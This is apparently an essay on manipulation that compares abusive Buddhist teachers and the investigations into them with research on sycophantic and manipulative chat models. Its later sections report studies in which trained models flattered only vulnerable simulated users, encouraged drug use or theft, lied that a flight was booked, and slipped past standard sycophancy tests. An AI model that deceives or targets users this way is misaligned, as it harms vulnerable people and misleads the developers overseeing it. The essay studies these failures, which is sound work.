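Under Noggle's original test, whether the self-serving teacher is tricking his student depends on how well he has fooled himself. He is tricking her if he knows she has good reasons to keep her money, but not if he has sincerely come to believe that everyone who doubts him is attached. This is a bad result, because a Buddhist would expect a vain teacher without insight to deceive himself. Under Klenk's test he is still manipulative, since he would have talked about attachment whether or not it showed her anything true about herself. Marcia Baron similarly argues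 that a person can manipulate others without being aware of it, by aiming to get his way and being reckless about how.

Calling his harshness skillful means doesn't help the teacher on any of the tests, and it makes things worse by giving the student a reason to distrust her own objections. One of the standard tactics the encyclopedia lists is making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's, which people call gaslighting.

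The conscientious teacher passes every test, but only because the man can leave. If the man first had to give himself over to the teacher, as Buddhaghosa wants pupils to do, refusing the recommended practice would mean breaking that commitment, so the same advice could pressure him.

### Manipulation without intent

The AI model is the hardest case, because several tests for manipulation refer to what the advisor is trying to do. Human manipulators do not always have a conscious plan either. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne takes this to be the point of the presents, although Joan does not consciously intend it.

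The encyclopedia describes several ways to apply the concept of manipulation to machines. One could drop intent from the definition, keep it and conclude that machines never manipulate, or say that they manipulate in a looser sense. One could also follow Klenk, or blame designers who did not take enough care. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* shows how Klenk extends his view to artifacts. Because a website's design can serve a function that no individual intended, he asks what function an influence serves instead of what anyone meant by it.

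For a chat model, the test is whether training would have favored the same reply even if it had revealed no reasons to the user. It would have if training rewards only approval and a warm but empty reply earns as much approval as a helpful one. This is only partly true if the reward also depends on whether a reply examines the user's assumptions. Klenk thinks one either manipulates or doesn't, which is hard to apply to a system that learns from several signals at once.

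*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and finds problems with each.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by diagramming what affects what and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues think preference training probably gives models an incentive to win raters' approval by any means, including an authoritative tone that hides mistakes. But usually a fixed reward model scores each reply, so nothing the model writes changes the person who produced the ratings. Replies are rewarded for resembling text that pleased people in the past. Training on what a real user does over weeks would create a path through that user's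 later beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimizing over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate people, since it can't make anyone addicted in a single step.

A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, so Carroll and colleagues also require intent, which they define without assuming the system has a mind. A system intends a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. One promising sign of intent is that the system changes its methods to keep its influence when the world changes. Suppose the widow says that compliments make her suspicious. If the model merely stops complimenting her, it may be following her wishes, but if it switches to another way of getting the same approval, it looks more like it is planning. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent,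 and a language model has no readily accessible list of goals to check.

If manipulation has to be covert, we need to know what must be hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) lists three possibilities: the intended result, the psychological mechanism, and how the influence came about. If hiding the last were enough, any undisclosed AI text would be manipulative, even a correct train timetable. The paper also imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells them, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Nothing about the rebuke itself is hidden, so someone looking only for hidden influence could easily miss the shaming.

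Whether an action harms someone depends on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. In the earlier calculation, agreeing with the widow does 0.2 units of good and warning her does 0.6. If saying nothing does no good, agreeing leaves her 0.2 units better off than silence would but 0.4 units worse off than the warning would, and a developer could truthfully report either figure.

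These choices affect what researchers measure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires a process that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark with 15 manipulation strategies, includes gaining trust by excessively catering to users. A model that flatters the widow out of habit, with no goal for her, would probably not meet the first two definitions, but *CogManip* could count the flattery if it shaped her decision.

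### "Complacent" models and boundary failures

Germani and Spitale use "complacency" to mean a model's built-in tendency to leave what the user says unchallenged, because they prefer a term that doesn't imply a motive. Researchers can measure it by counting how often a model accepts false premises or offers unrequested corrections. Well-meaning developers can produce a complacent model by accident. But if developers exploit this tendency to keep users comfortable and coming back, they may be manipulating people through the model, even if the model itself has no aims.

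The fact that every reply has to have some tone doesn't justify choosing a pleasant one, though such developers might argue that it does. In the encyclopedia's example, passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

"Complacent" describes a model that lets the widow's story about the buyer stand. The word is too mild for the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which fueled anger and urged people toward impulsive acts. Whether or not the model had a motive, those replies went beyond passive agreement because they added something the user had not said.

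Li and colleagues apply their three-part test to the text, so it doesn't depend on motives. They call sycophancy a boundary failure, because the model's friendliness has gone too far. In one of their examples, a user says that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is ready for a top conference. The model can mention the introduction's strengths and suggest checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns without crossing the boundary. Replying that the advisor is probably too cautious does cross it, because nothing the user has shown justifies that much certainty, and a reader can see this without knowing whether the paper is good.

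Three annotators applied the test to 48 items. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.72 on whether moving toward the user's view had made the reply less rigorous, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue to agree with. The pilot is small, but it suggests that people can judge a reply's loss of rigor more consistently than they can identify what the model was responding to.

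The boundary test checks for sycophancy, and its results can differ from those of a test for manipulation. A model may have learned to recommend a second look only because raters enjoy balanced advice. Its reply would pass the boundary test but fail Klenk's. The self-serving teacher, by contrast, manipulates his student by contradicting her. The boundary test is more practical for checking a model's output, because an outsider can apply it without knowing how the developers trained the model. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily face. That seems reasonable when nobody can question the speaker about its motives.

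### Whether a lack of insight is enough

Adams's argument implies the opposite of the Mahāyāna warning. A teacher who can't foresee how students will respond can't fully control them, so his ignorance gives them some protection. The tests for hidden influence and pressure don't depend on the teacher's insight. An unrealized teacher passes both if he says what he is doing and accepts a refusal, and a teacher with a secret plan fails the test for hidden influence even if he is a buddha.

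On the trickery account, whether a teacher's lack of insight makes his fitted words manipulative depends on whose standards apply. By his own standards, lack of insight is closer to an excuse, because a teacher who doesn't know his view is faulty isn't trying to pass on a fault. If the standards are objective and the speaker needn't be trying to mislead, lack of insight would be enough. Mahāyāna Buddhists think unawakened people take things to have fixed natures, so nearly everything such people say could spread the mistake. But then a stranger who gives a traveler directions to the station would be manipulating him, and the word "manipulation" would no longer identify anything worth avoiding.

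Klenk's account comes closest to Vimalakīrti's worry. Someone driven by attachment will often say whatever gets the result, without much caring whether the listener understands. On this account, though, a lack of insight would be enough for manipulation only if unrealized people never cared about the listener's understanding for its own sake. Buddhaghosa's conscientious teacher is a counterexample, since he would be ashamed to win a pupil over with something he had made up. If Klenk's second condition is taken literally, he would count as manipulative whenever his ignorance left a pupil confused, which is a reason to revise the condition.

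Ignorance matters more to why manipulation is wrong than to what makes an act manipulative. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. The welfarist ground is that people usually know their own lives best, and manipulators replace their choices with those of outsiders who lack information. Both a teacher without insight and a model that knows the widow only from four sentences are such outsiders. A buddha is not, so if welfare were all that mattered, he could manipulate her without doing wrong. But the Kantian ground, that manipulation takes away people's agency and insults their dignity, applies to him as much as to anyone.

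## Whether recognized realization has protected students

If insight keeps teachers honest in their use of skillful means, realized teachers should harm their students less than other teachers do. This claim is very hard to test because researchers can identify which teachers a lineage or a following regards as realized, but can't confirm that those teachers are.

Tibetan Buddhists recognize some teachers as *tulkus*, reincarnations of earlier masters, often when they are small children. Other teachers inherit a position from a father, or from a master who names them as heir. The people who vouch for a teacher usually belong to the same tradition and have no independent way to examine the teacher's mind. By the time a student arrives, the teacher already has a title and a position of authority.

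The three cases below all come from Tibetan Buddhism in the West. They can show whether recognition guarantees safety, and what people around a recognized teacher do when he harms someone. Because these cases are known for what went wrong, they can't show how common misconduct is.

### Chögyam Trungpa and "crazy wisdom"

Chögyam Trungpa (1939–1987) founded the organization now called Shambhala. In *Sacred Spaces, Silent Suffering*, the Vajrayāna nuns Choedron and Dadon (2026) credit him with coining "crazy wisdom", a term for unconventional acts by which enlightened people give others deeper insight. They also cite well-documented allegations of heavy drinking, sexual predation and at least one incident in which students were stripped and humiliated against their will. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, describes crazy wisdom as the use of bizarre and sometimes abusive methods.

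Trungpa taught crazy wisdom, so his students had a favorable explanation for shocking behavior before they saw any. No investigation has settled the allegations against him. The law firm that Shambhala hired in 2018 left out incidents from before the 1990s because they would be difficult to investigate properly.

Trungpa's chosen heir, Ösel Tendzin, took over in 1987 and died of complications from HIV in 1990. Butler (1990) reported that Tendzin went on having unprotected sex without telling his partners he was infected, and that he had believed he had "extraordinary means of protection". If he was sincere, confidence in his own spiritual standing made him more dangerous than an ordinary man with the same diagnosis. Trungpa's endorsement had helped give him that standing.

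### Sogyal Rinpoche and the 2018 report

Sogyal Rinpoche wrote *The Tibetan Book of Living and Dying* and led Rigpa, an international network of Buddhist centers. In a July 2017 letter, eight current and former students accused him of physical, sexual and emotional abuse. Rigpa's British and American charities hired Karen Baxter, a lawyer at Lewis Silkin, to investigate.

For her *Report to the Boards of Trustees*, Baxter (2018) took evidence from 22 witnesses. Thirteen, including some who were still senior students, said that Sogyal had hit them. She concluded, on the civil standard of proof (more likely than not), that he had seriously abused some members of his inner circle physically, sexually and emotionally. Senior people in Rigpa had known of at least some of this and had failed to act.

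Baxter did not uphold every allegation. She found too little evidence that Sogyal had sexual relationships with girls under 16, and none that he demanded money from students to fund his lifestyle. She also recorded that many people felt they had benefited greatly from his teaching. Sogyal was ill with cancer and gave no interview. He wrote that he had never knowingly set out to harm anyone, and Baxter treated his position as neither an admission nor a denial.

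Several witnesses told her that his methods were known as "crazy wisdom" or "skilful means". Some examples were harmless enough, such as sending a student up a mountain to see whether the sun had set. A senior student said that the teacher's anger was not uncontrolled and was a way of showing people something. A former instructor said that students learned to call it "wrathful compassion" and had to show they could see it this way to receive the highest teachings.

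Baxter could partly test this defense, because a teaching method should depend on what the student needs. Witnesses said the beatings followed Sogyal's quarrels with his girlfriends. One said that every day for ten days he came back from a girlfriend's chalet and punched the same attendant in the stomach. Baxter concluded that on many occasions he was venting his own frustration. She added that even if he had meant to help, he had caused real harm, knocking one person unconscious and leaving others bleeding.

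In August 2016 he punched a nun in the stomach in front of hundreds of people. The next day the students heard her account, in which she said that all was well and that the punch was part of her training. She later described the punch as soft and not abusive, and said she had cried for another reason. Baxter noticed that the senior students also spoke of "soft" punches, and suspected that they had agreed on what to say. One witness, who sat ten meters away, was ashamed of having stayed silent.

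*Charity Inquiry* (2020), by the Charity Commission for England and Wales, also found that Sogyal had abused students. A trustee, Patrick Gaffney, had told the Commission that the physical acts he saw were occasional and meant as a teaching method. The Commission disqualified him from being a trustee for eight years and permanently removed another trustee, Susan Burrows, for failing to act on what she knew.

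### Sakyong Mipham and the 2019 findings

Sakyong Mipham, Trungpa's son, led Shambhala when women accused him of sexual misconduct in 2018. The Shambhala Interim Board (2019) published the results of an investigation by Selina Bath, of the Halifax law firm Wickwire Holm. A hundred people contacted her, and she spoke with 75. Forty-two of those conversations concerned possible sexual misconduct, and ten of them related to Mipham.

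Bath fully investigated two claims against Mipham. In the first, a student said that he had drunkenly kissed and groped her after a party in 2011. Mipham admitted the kiss, other witnesses confirmed the incident, and Bath found sexual misconduct. In the second, she found it more likely than not that he had attempted sexual relations with a student, which she classed as sexual and clergy misconduct. She did not find that a sexual assault had occurred or substantiate the claim that he had tried to force the woman to have sex with other men, and she found no evidence for an allegation about teenagers. Mipham denied these more serious allegations in a sworn statement.

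The student had learned to see Mipham as a perfect being, and while he groped her she wondered whether it was "a test of some kind". Bath's published findings don't record Mipham himself defending the kiss as a teaching. In 2019, some of his former attendants published a letter about his behavior. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, one wrote that he had at first been excited to see Mipham continue his father's crazy wisdom.

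*The arc of a crisis* (2025), Holly Gayley's account of the aftermath as a scholar, practitioner and survivor, describes how the revelations shattered the community and led to Mipham's eventual separation from the organization. New allegations have emerged elsewhere. Willamette Week's *A Buddhist Leader in Portland Is on Leave After Allegations of Sexual Misconduct* (2026) reports a former student's unproven allegation that the leader of Maitripa College used his position for years to obtain sex from her.

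### If these teachers lacked realization

Many Buddhists would say that men who behave like this have no deep insight, so their conduct is not evidence against such insight. The evidence about Sogyal fits this reading well. A man who hits his attendants after a quarrel with his girlfriend is a fair example of what Vimalakīrti called means without wisdom.

The defense is stronger because Buddhists set the standard long before the scandals. In *What Can Buddhist Studies Offer Survivors?* (2026), by Cape, Finnegan and colleagues, Kali Nyima Cape cites Yeshe-Ö, a Tibetan lama of the tenth and eleventh centuries, who attacked tantric practitioners as lustful and lacking in compassion. He accepted that everything is empty but still told them to consider the karmic results of their acts. Another Tibetan text forbids yogis to hit, scold or berate a consort, and Atiśa prohibited sex with women who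 do not want it. These authors did not accept claims of insight as permission to harm.

Choedron and Dadon make a similar case from within Vajrayāna. They quote a Tibetan proverb that compares failing to examine a guru to drinking poison, and complain that some schools don't emphasize such warnings enough. They think the tradition has the right safeguards but communities neglected them.

The Rigpa evidence supports the complaint about neglect. Baxter found that many of the students she met had not understood what the relationship with a tantric teacher might involve until they were in it. One said that Sogyal gave initiations freely and that students discovered "bit by bit" what they had committed to. Students who didn't know they were making a commitment could hardly have spent years examining the teacher first.

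### If no failure can count against the doctrine

Critics reply that this defense works for any teacher, whatever he does. His followers treat his realization as a reason to trust him until a scandal, and then conclude that he never had it. If realization is defined to include good conduct, then "realized teachers do not abuse students" is true by definition and cannot help students judge whether their current teacher is safe.

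Amy Langenberg, who contributed to the same roundtable as Cape, criticizes the unexamined idea that abusive Buddhism is not real Buddhism. Cape adds that abusers use doctrine to groom people and then to justify abusing them, so survivors have to argue with what looks like the whole of Buddhist orthodoxy as well as with one man. Cape still values the older Buddhist criticisms of abuse, but she declines to call the doctrines that rationalize it un-Buddhist. Gleig, Jacoby and Langenberg (2026), in *Editors' Introduction*, likewise call abuse a structural problem that involves Buddhist history, institutions and even doctrines.

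At Rigpa, many witnesses understood that criticizing the teacher would break *samaya*, the bond between tantric teacher and student, and that those who broke it faced the worst of the hells. One witness said that when a student called a beating abusive, Sogyal called her an idiot and a bad Buddhist. When doctrine is used this way, students keep quiet about evidence that might show a teacher to be a fraud, and the community then takes their silence as a sign that he isn't one.

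Both readings could be partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of unrealized teachers harm students and that no realized teacher does. If half of all recognized teachers are realized, 5% of recognized teachers will harm students, half the rate among unrealized teachers without a title. Now suppose that students' deference doubles the rate among recognized teachers who are not realized, from 10% to 20%. The rate among all recognized teachers rises to 10%, the same as among unrealized teachers without a title. Recognition then no longer protects students, even though realized teachers still harm no one.

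Nobody has reliable figures on whether recognized teachers commit less misconduct than others. Researchers would need to compare them with similar teachers who lack the title, and to count misconduct that victims never report. Even if a good study found no difference, it would not show whether recognition picks the wrong people or realization fails to protect students. The three cases show that recognition is not enough to make a teacher safe, but they leave open whether realization itself would be.

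### The Dalai Lama's advice

In March 1993 the Dalai Lama met 22 Western Buddhist teachers in Dharamsala, India. The Network for Western Buddhist Teachers afterward issued an open letter, which is the teachers' statement, not his. The text in Tricycle's *Path to Peace* tells students to choose a teacher through personal investigation, reason and experience. It also tells them to confront unethical conduct and, if the teacher doesn't reform, to publicize any misconduct for which there is irrefutable evidence. Info-Buddhism's *Open Letter* includes the next sentence, which says this applies regardless of any good the teacher has done or any commitment the student has made to him.

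The Dalai Lama has said much the same in his own name. On 1 August 2017, weeks after the letter about Sogyal, he spoke at a seminar in Leh, northern India. Buddhistdoor's *Dalai Lama Turns Spotlight on Fallibility of Buddhist Teachers in Public Address* quotes him calling Sogyal a very good friend who had "been disgraced". In a transcript in Buddhism Controversy Blog's *HH Dalai Lama And Others Speak Out About Sogyal Rinpoche & His Behaviour* (2017), he tells students to make misconduct public through newspapers and radio. He said lamas who don't care about the Buddha's teaching may still care about losing face.

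This is hard to reconcile with the Karmapa's advice that students who notice a few faults after committing themselves should not complain. The two might be compatible if "a few faults" means a bad temper and not a crime. Mingyur Rinpoche, another Tibetan teacher, makes roughly this distinction in an article quoted in LMU Munich's *Bewahrung und Transfer des Wissens der Tibetischen Medizin*. He writes that exposing abuse does not breach samaya if the abuse is extreme or long-standing, or if the teacher refuses to take responsibility.

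The Dalai Lama's remark about face relies on a corrupt teacher's wish for other people's approval, the same wish that can lead a teacher to flatter a crowd. Publicity turns that wish into a restraint without anyone needing to know what the teacher has realized.

Irrefutable evidence is a very high standard to ask for, however, since much of the abuse happened in private. A former Rigpa trustee told Baxter that they had written Sogyal a ten-page letter of concern in October 1992 and sent the Dalai Lama a copy. Sogyal retired nearly 25 years later. Tricycle's *Buddha Buzz Weekly* (2018) points out that the Dalai Lama's influence is also limited, because his support can't guarantee changes in Buddhist institutions around the world.

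### Whether practice reduces self-regard

Psychologists can't measure realization, but they can test whether meditation makes ordinary people less self-important. In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four. In both experiments, people rated themselves more favorably just after practicing than when they hadn't practiced recently.

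The researchers' explanation is that practicing a skill makes it more central to how people see themselves, and people tend to overrate themselves on whatever is central. A pianist who practices daily comes to care about being a good pianist, and someone who practices humility or kindness could likewise come to care about being unusually humble or kind. That would explain how a teacher could be vain only about his selflessness.

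The experiments lasted weeks and involved ordinary students, so a Buddhist can object that they measured beginners. They also measured self-ratings, and thinking well of oneself after a class is very different from abusing someone. The results are still evidence against the assumption that more practice automatically means less ego.

In *An Exploration of Spiritual Superiority*, Vonk and Visser (2021) ran three surveys, of 533, 2,223 and 965 people, rather than repeating the earlier experiments. Feelings of spiritual superiority correlated with communal narcissism, an inflated view of one's own helpfulness and warmth. But people trained in mindfulness scored lower on spiritual superiority than people trained in "energetic" methods such as aura reading. The surveys can't show whether training made people feel superior or attracted those who already did, though they do suggest that not all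 spiritual training is alike.

The evidence on compassion is also mixed. In *Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering*, Condon and colleagues (2013) put 39 people in a waiting room with no free chairs. Some had taken an eight-week meditation course, and the rest were still waiting to take it. When an actor came in on crutches, about half of the meditators gave up their seat, compared with roughly one in six of the others. The study measured what people did, and the difference was large, but with only 39 participants, a few different decisions would have changed the result a lot.

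*The Limited Prosocial Effects of Meditation* (Kreplin et al., 2018) pooled randomized trials and found that meditation appeared to increase compassion and empathy but did not reduce aggression or prejudice. Compassion increased only when the control group did nothing and the meditation teacher was also an author of the study. Enthusiastic teaching or the participants' expectations may therefore explain part of this gain.

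Research on meditation and guilt bears more directly on teachers who have hurt someone. In eight experiments with more than 1,400 people, Hafenbrack and colleagues (2022) found that briefly focusing on the breath reduced guilt and made people less willing to make amends to someone they had harmed. People who practiced loving-kindness meditation were more willing to make amends than those who focused on the breath. The title, *Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation*, overstates the case a little, since the kind of meditation mattered.

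The former Rigpa instructor described something similar in students. Meditators are commonly taught to let go of whatever thoughts and feelings arise. The instructor said that students at Rigpa did this with their disgust at seeing Sogyal humiliate people, when they should have taken that disgust seriously. Calm is useful to teachers and students, but it can weaken their moral objections as well as their cravings.

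None of these studies followed recognized masters or recorded how they treated students, so they can't show whether realization or decades of practice would make a teacher safe. They do give students a reason to watch how a teacher behaves, however long that teacher has meditated.

### What a student or a user can check

A student who can't verify a teacher's insight has to judge the teacher by conduct, results and what outsiders find. At Rigpa, all three misled people.

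A teacher's conduct is most informative when he is not performing. Sogyal's public teaching impressed many people, but his attendants saw how he behaved after a quarrel. It is useful to ask whether a teacher's harshness depends on the student's needs or on his own mood, and what happens to someone who says no. A witness who had watched others push back against Sogyal said that it only made things worse for them.

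A teacher's effect on students is harder to judge than it looks. Newcomers saw senior students take Sogyal's blows without complaint, assumed the blows must be doing them good, and kept silent too, which encouraged the next newcomers to assume the same. The many students who felt helped were mostly outside the inner circle, so even an honest survey of all the members could have missed the abuse. A prospective student would have learned more from a few people who had worked closely with Sogyal and then left.

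Outside checks work only if the outsider looks for independent evidence. The Charity Commission heard allegations of serious sexual abuse by Sogyal in 1994 and met all four trustees that November. Its records are incomplete, but it appears to have accepted assurances from most of the trustees and done nothing more. After 2017 it had the students' letter and Baxter's report, and it used its legal powers to obtain information itself. It opened its formal inquiry only after deciding that Rigpa had made too little progress on Baxter's findings, so even a good report needed somebody able to enforce it.

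People who take advice from an AI model also can't see whether it understands what is good for them. A fluent answer about compassion is no better evidence of that than a lama's title, and the company that offers assurances has an interest in being believed. Like the approval of Rigpa's outer circle, satisfied users' approval is sincere but may be little evidence of how the people who depended on the model most have fared. The widow can at least ask the model what would change its assessment of her buyer, and then ask someone who has never met either of them.

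## What happens to people when models adapt to them

Researchers cannot randomly assign students to a guru or a flatterer to compare the effects, but they can fairly easily prepare agreeable and critical versions of a chat model and assign volunteers to them at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

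### Advice that takes the user's side

Two of the experiments used disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on whether they were at fault. In all four disputes, the forum had blamed the person telling the story, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had judged them not at fault. Participants imagined being that person and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behavior.

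The table gives the average rating of people who received agreement minus the average of those who received criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

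Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In the messages the researchers analyzed, 75% of people who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The effects on ratings were smaller in the live chats, perhaps because people knew their own quarrels better than the imagined ones.

Participants rated the agreeable replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and in the live chats were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the same replies that left people less willing to make amends.

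Warm wording made no difference to people's judgments of the dispute. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI-written, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who thought the advisor was objective. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version they had talked to. Someone who asks a chatbot for a neutral view of a family quarrel may therefore get their own view back without noticing.

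According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither version had to work out who was at fault, so the critical one was not exercising the judgment of a wise friend. The experiment also had no neutral version for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism. The researchers looked at neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

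They also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, so some participants may have been in the right, and persuading them to apologize would not clearly have helped them. The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined disputes, where the forum had agreed on who was at fault, although that judgment reflects its users' norms. Nearly all the measurements were of beliefs and intentions just after the advice. The "dependence" in the title refers mainly to people's trust in the model and their stated wish to return, and the researchers did not check whether they did.

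Hall and Hart published an experiment in October 2026 that included the ordinary chatbot missing from this comparison. Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees") describes how 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thinking more fully. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that Cheng's agreeable version was not unrealistically agreeable.

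### Telling both sides that they are right

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often models side with users without being told to. They gave 11 models general requests for advice and counted how many replies endorsed what the user had done or meant to do. People answering the same requests endorsed it 39% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that every model did so more often, with the gap ranging from 38 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 55 for Llama-17B.

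These rates count only the replies that took an explicit stance, 885 of 3,027 for a typical model, so they don't show that models endorse nearly everything. But the models also took the poster's side in 51% of the forum disputes where users had blamed the poster. In response to statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a stance.

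*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers more than explicit endorsement. It is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by validating their feelings, avoiding clear guidance, accepting how they frame a problem, or taking their side in a moral conflict.

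On the general advice questions, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. On average across advice questions and forum disputes, models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did.

Some of this is only good manners. One question comes from a 32-year-old mother who wants to be more confident about making friends. A person suggested a mother-and-baby group, while the model DeepSeek began by telling her that her feelings were completely normal. *ELEPHANT* counts DeepSeek's opening as validation but acknowledges that such a reply can be helpful. The human answers came from Reddit and professional advice columnists, who are probably blunter than a friend would be.

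The result of the moral conflicts test is harder to explain away. The researchers took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had decided the poster was not in the wrong, and used GPT-4o to retell each from the other person's side. They then asked each model for a verdict on both versions. In 48% of cases, the models told both people they were not in the wrong.

In one dispute, a mother and daughter's discussion of birth control turned into an argument, and the mother called her daughter young and stupid. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them asked, while Google's Gemini faulted the mother both times. A good teacher might comfort both women and would certainly speak to them differently, but would not give them contradictory verdicts. The models could answer only with one of the forum's two verdicts, which left no room for such subtlety, and a retelling can make a wrongdoer more sympathetic than the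 original post did. Even so, the result fits the prediction that a model trained on approval will learn to agree with whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* also found that human preference datasets reward socially sycophantic replies.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce a model that flatters only some users, which is harder to catch than one that flatters everyone. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

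The model behaved almost entirely well at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging simulated therapy clients to use drugs or steal if they wanted encouragement. In another setting, a booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it told them their flight was booked.

The researchers then made most of the therapy clients reward sound advice instead of this kind of flattery. These clients' background descriptions implied that they were independent and made their own decisions. The rest seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't state that anyone was gullible.

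This model learned to tell its listeners apart, as Vimalakīrti told Pūrṇa to do, but only by whether they would reward bad advice. The sound advice it gave the other 98% does not show care for them, because they got it for the same reason that the vulnerable clients got encouragement. If the independent clients had begun to reward encouragement too, training would have pushed the model to encourage them as well. By Klenk's test, the model would count as manipulative even toward people it advised well, because training selected its replies only for approval.

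When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It did so even in cases designed to make that justification difficult, and it was often willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit. The training had not included written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications. Members of Rigpa similarly explained Sogyal's blows as compassion. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer. Even so, the result means that a model's appeal to a user's well-being is poor evidence that its advice will help them.

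Selective flattery is also hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no change when only 2% of the therapy clients were vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs.

Two remedies worked poorly. When the researchers added ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, the model scored better on the tests but still gave much the same harmful advice in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about reservations and began asking users whether they really wanted to travel.

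All of these users were simulated, and the largest model the researchers tested, a version of Google's Gemma 2, was small by commercial standards. The researchers argue that the danger is real as long as a few actual users give this kind of feedback. Feedback from paid raters is somewhat safer, because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its reply and so can't tailor the reply to that person's weaknesses.

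Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found part of this pattern in commercial models, which agreed more with mistaken users when given a profile of the user. Nobody had trained those models on the users' approval, so the result supports the claim that models use personal information to agree with people, but not the claim that they learn to seek out vulnerable people. The effect of real users' approval on a commercial model was tested by accident in April 2025.

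### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over two days, finishing on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The company's first and simpler explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, which produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

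OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which were very close to what the new reward encouraged, so a model that had become better at pleasing people would naturally pass.

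Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had no measurement to support their concern, but they were judging the replies themselves rather than users' reactions to them. OpenAI has since committed to letting such judgments block a release even when the measurements look good.

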